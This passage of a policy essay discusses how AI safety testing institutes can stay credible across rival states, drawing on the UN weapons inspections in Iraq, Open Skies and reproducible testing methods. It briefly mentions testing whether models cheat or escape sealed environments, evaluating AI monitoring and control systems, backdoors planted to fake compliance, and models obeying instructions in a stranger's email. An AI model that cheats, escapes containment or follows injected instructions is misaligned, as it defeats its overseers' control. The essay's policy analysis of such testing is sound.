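But an agreement between the two leading countries could also look like an agreement against all the others. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. The United States and the Soviet Union, also rivals, had together drafted most of the treaty that Singh attacked in 1998.

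## What keeps a safety body credible across borders

The United States and China rarely endorse a safety finding together, so most testers have to convince people who distrust the government behind the tests. Six arrangements can help. A safety body can separate itself from intelligence and trade agencies, test domestic products the same way as foreign ones, and publish methods that others can rerun. It can also have its work checked by people the doubters trust, offer something in return for access, and draw its staff and money from many states. The United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq showed the benefits and limits of separation and international staffing.

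### Separation from intelligence and trade agencies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check everything except the nuclear programme, which went to the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNSCOM did much of its job well. A panel chaired by Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, reviewed its record and concluded that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had hidden until 1995.

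UNSCOM borrowed almost all its inspectors from governments, which paid their salaries. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried equipment that recorded the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, but the same forces also guarded the president. American officials gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes newspaper reports from January 1999 that this material had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

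A second story that March was worse. American technicians had installed equipment in 1996 to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military messages. As Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts, this operation was unrelated to banned weapons, and UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it. A White House spokesman answered that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

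Iraq had already barred inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UN staff left just before the December air strikes, so the scandal alone did not end the inspections. But it made it very hard to send the same body back. Russia called for its abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Inspectors stayed out of Iraq until November 2002, and during their absence Iraq resumed work on banned missiles, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*.

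Separating inspectors from national intelligence agencies makes it harder for them to get the intelligence they need. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that defectors go to governments, not to UN offices. He wanted governments to send tips to a single officer and get nothing in return, and he said he would dismiss anyone who also worked for another agency. He admitted that inspectors might still have to tell governments what they were interested in, which would give away some information.

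An AI institute could adopt the same rule. It needs to learn from intelligence agencies how hostile hackers work, but it doesn't have to tell them what it finds in a foreign company's unreleased model. Someone outside the institute would have to check that it kept the rule, since few people are reassured by a promise they can't verify, like the CIA's 2014 pledge on vaccination programmes.

The American institute is harder to separate from trade policy because it belongs to the Commerce Department. If it left the department, it would lose the measurement expertise of its parent agency, NIST. An easier step would be to follow Amorim's panel, which wanted inspectors to keep public comments factual and leave political judgements to the Security Council. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did the opposite when he put a boast about American dominance above the institute's DeepSeek findings.

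### The same published tests for a country's own products

People accept a test more easily when the tester submits to it too. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Despite this reciprocity, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, as relations worsened.

The inspections of Iraq were not reciprocal. Iraq cited suspected Israeli and Iranian weapons as a reason for its own programmes, and Israel had not signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. This did not excuse Iraq, but the inspectors could do nothing about the other two countries, because their mandate covered only Iraq.

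For AI, equal treatment would mean publishing a full report on each major American model as well as each Chinese one, and asking all of them the same basic political questions.

A safety institute that publishes the faults of domestic companies as well as foreign ones mainly risks losing the goodwill of companies at home. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that mishandles it, if no law compels them to share. Rost gives the British institute the lowest rating, "failing", for its power to correct what it oversees, because it cannot demand disclosure or block a release. An institute without those powers will find it easier to publish Moonshot's faults than OpenAI's, however honest its staff are. Gaining them would improve its reputation abroad more than any statement of impartiality.

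### Methods that others can rerun

An outsider can make cheating risky by repeating only part of a study. Suppose a tester publishes results for 40 tasks, four of them falsified. Someone who reruns ten tasks at random has a 70% chance of hitting at least one false result, and with 20 tasks the chance is 95%. AI models' results vary from run to run, so the outsider would need to repeat each task several times before calling a mismatch a lie.

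Open weights let outsiders do this without permission, and also measure how much retraining it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The weights reveal much less about the training data, so they have not settled the accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic. They also don't show how a company filters requests on its own website.

Good software makes checking easier. The British institute gives away its testing program, Inspect, and the Network of AI institutes has used it alongside a Singaporean program in a joint exercise. Rost notes that Inspect would remain available if the institute lost its political support.

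Openness has drawbacks. Testers must replace published questions once developers have trained on them. Thurnherr puts detailed testing methods in a grey area, because instructions for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities would help criminals do the same. Most people in Jakarta or Lagos will never rerun the tests themselves, so it also matters whom they trust to do it.

### Checks by people the doubters trust

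Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country that distrusted foreign observers could inspect their aircraft before the flight to make sure that it carried no weapons and only the agreed sensors, or it could supply its own aircraft for them to use. Kano's governor similarly ended his boycott of polio vaccination once the state's own people had chosen the vaccine.

Similarly, UNMOVIC had a 16-member College of Commissioners that advised Blix and discussed his reports before they went to the divided Security Council. The college included people from all five permanent members, of which Russia, France and China had wanted to lift sanctions while the United States and Britain refused. The commissioners were supposed to serve as individuals, but UNMOVIC concedes that some expressed national views. It still counted the college as a success, because governments could raise objections there before taking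 them to the Council.

A checker chosen by doubters may work for their government and try to suppress an unwelcome result. Checkers should therefore be allowed to watch the test, pick some of the questions and publish a dissent, but should have no veto. An AI institute could offer these rights to an Indonesian or Brazilian laboratory now, though this would bring some delay and a few awkward questions.

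### Something in return for access

States accept nuclear inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Rost credits this bargain for the inspection system's survival over more than five decades. The 2011 flu framework is similar: countries provide virus samples in exchange for a share of the vaccines.

Iraq's case shows how a vague offer can fail to win cooperation. The Security Council's 1999 resolution promised to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days, but it did not clearly define cooperation or guarantee that sanctions would end permanently. *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, gives this as the reason Iraq rejected the resolution, though it adds that Iraq apparently hoped sanctions would erode anyway. Iraqi officials had long complained that whatever they did,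 the inspectors would want more.

AI institutes could offer time on powerful computers, testing tools or early warning of security flaws to countries that take part in their work. The offer should be specific and include a delivery date. Even so, countries may cooperate without believing in the work, and the bargain lasts only while both sides want it. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 after giving notice. Gifts can also arouse suspicion, as free polio drops did in Kano, Nigeria.

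### Staff and money from many states

UNMOVIC's designers tried to remove the features that had let American intelligence into UNSCOM.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | On loan from governments | UN employees, from a roster covering more than 50 countries |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then 0.8% of Iraq's oil sales | A share of Iraq's oil sales |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
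| Training | Mostly on the job | Several weeks before deployment |

Changing who employed the inspectors probably mattered more than changing who funded them. UNSCOM began receiving oil money in 1996, the same year American technicians hid the antennas. It then depended less on donors for money, but it still used their people and machines.

UNMOVIC worked quickly once it entered Iraq, carrying out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. In February 2003, UNMOVIC (2003) reported that Iraq had nearly always given prompt access and that inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that it knew of visits in advance. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new staffing, because American troops were gathering in the Gulf and Iraq had a strong reason to cooperate.

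The redesign did not stop the accusations. In January 2003 Saddam said that the inspectors were doing "purely intelligence work" but offered no specific evidence, according to CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise*. Powell reports in *Hans Blix speaks to CNN's Christiane Amanpour on Disarming Iraq* that Blix later granted that Saddam had a "valid fear" that findings about ordinary weapons would reach foreign spies. Staff rules also could not prevent governments from spying on the inspectors. An Australian journalist said in 2004 that intelligence agencies had recorded Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq, according to the German broadcaster DW. Dawn's *Blix says he suspects US spied on him* (2004) reports that Blix also suspected the United States of bugging his home and office but had no hard evidence.

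UNMOVIC could not prevent the war either. Powerful governments can ignore an inspectorate even when it is independent and right. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day. Blix told the Security Council that June that they had found no evidence of continuing or revived weapons programmes (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003), and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. He had also warned that it was wrong to conclude that a weapon exists "just because it is unaccounted for" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The next year he was still angry at how American and British leaders had used his team's findings (DW, *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, 2004).

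Independence also took time and made expertise harder to get. UNMOVIC spent more than two years preparing, though it was waiting for Iraq's permission anyway. Governments had often lent UNSCOM their best experts for free, at least at first, and people who have produced biological or chemical weapons come from very few countries. UNMOVIC lists unity among the Security Council's permanent members as its first condition for effective inspections, ahead of independence. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, also saw shaky political support as UNSCOM's weakness.

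Nobody has built an AI testing body this way. The UN's scientific panel has members from many countries, but it reviews research and does no testing. An international body could start fairly cheaply with a roster of trained testers whom it calls up and pays for each job. It would face the same shortage of experts, since many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for a few companies in the United States and China.

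### Tests that rival states could share

A joint testing body would need tests that rivals can safely show each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of work on whether sharing each would make AI more powerful, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Kind of work | How suitable for rivals | Main danger |
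|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims, such as how much computing power a company used | More | Inspectors learn about chips and data-centre security |
| Shared protocols, such as what counts as an AI incident | More | States write the rules to suit themselves |
| Shared computers and software | Less | A rival uses them to build stronger models |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Less | Methods reveal how to draw those abilities out |

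Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Some AI tests pass the same check. Testing how often a model invents facts or shows bias doesn't reveal how to build a weapon, and Bucknall and colleagues also see little danger in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI. Tests of whether a model cheats or escapes a sealed environment would probably pass too, and models from both countries have shown those faults. Biological weapons tests would not, because the questions can contain dangerous knowledge. Early experiments suggest that testers may be able to run a model against secret questions without revealing them, which could eventually allow some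 of these tests to pass.

Countries can disagree about safety cooperation even when it carries little technical risk. Washington and Beijing could safely swap tests for political bias, but they would quarrel over what counts as an unbiased answer about Taiwan. Protocols also reveal few secrets, but Washington wants to dominate international standards, and China has promoted its own standards through international bodies. The list of areas suitable for cooperation comes from researchers at American, British, Canadian and French institutions, so a Chinese official might reasonably want to add to it.

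Jointly built verification tools need particular care because one side could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Working in public would also let a third country inspect the tools without joining either camp.

### National security, secrecy and hostile governments

A government can legitimately test a rival country's products without anyone's approval. The US needs to know whether a Chinese model that its agencies might use will obey instructions in a stranger's email, and China has the same interest in American models. The trouble starts when the office that does this testing also presents its verdicts to the world as neutral safety advice. A government could instead have its security agencies test for its own use and a separate body publish for everyone. That would divide a small pool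 of experts, and the two bodies might contradict each other in public, though a contradiction would at least suggest that they were separate.

Some results must stay secret, but a tester can still prove that it hasn't changed its questions. Before the test, it can run the file of secret questions through a standard formula that produces a short code, and publish the code. Later it shows the file to a checker whom the doubters trust, who runs the formula again. If the tester has changed even one question, the code will differ. The tester must be willing to give the checker access, and the checker still has to judge whether the questions were fair.

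A hostile government may denounce any finding, as Saddam Hussein denounced the reformed UN inspectors, but that matters less than what everyone else believes. Britain and the United States failed to win UN backing for the invasion of Iraq. The inspectors' reports that Iraq was giving them prompt access probably made the case for war harder to argue, although several Security Council members had doubted it from the start. A safety body that gives up on persuading the Chinese or US government can still persuade others, such as Kenya's health ministry.

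### Telling a sincere complaint from a tactical one

Accusations of bias are easy to make, and answering every one would exhaust any institute. It can help to sort them by asking whether the government complaining would accept the same result from a tester it had helped to choose. If it would, it objects to the tester, and a new one may satisfy it, but a government that would reject every tester objects to the result or to any testing at all.

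The complaining government has to accept or refuse the proposed test before anyone knows the result, and both sides should agree in advance what would count as a failure. Otherwise the government can accept and back out later. It can also accept and then reject every proposed tester, so the procedure needs a deadline. Each side could name one tester and let those two pick a third, as parties to a commercial arbitration often do.

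Kimi K3 would make a good trial for a team of mixed nationality, because its weights are public and the team wouldn't need Moonshot's permission. Beijing, which has called for AI rules under the UN, could nominate a Chinese member to serve with, say, a British and a Singaporean one, and agree to let the team publish whatever it found. If Beijing refused, third countries would have some reason to think it objects more to the findings than to Washington's role in them. Washington could face the same question about its own companies' models.

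The question works less well for other complaints. A poor country may refuse because it has no expert to nominate, and then training should come first. The American delegate who opposed the UN's scientific panel called it overreach. That complaint is about the UN's right to act, so no choice of experts would answer it. A government can hold that view sincerely, but its sincerity is harder to believe when it also publishes verdicts on other countries' products.

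The answer also doesn't settle whether the accusation is true. Iraq would almost certainly have failed this test in the early 1990s, when it was hiding a biological weapons programme and didn't want any competent inspector to find it. But it also accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence for a few powerful governments, and by 1999 Washington had admitted enough to show that Iraq was at least partly right.
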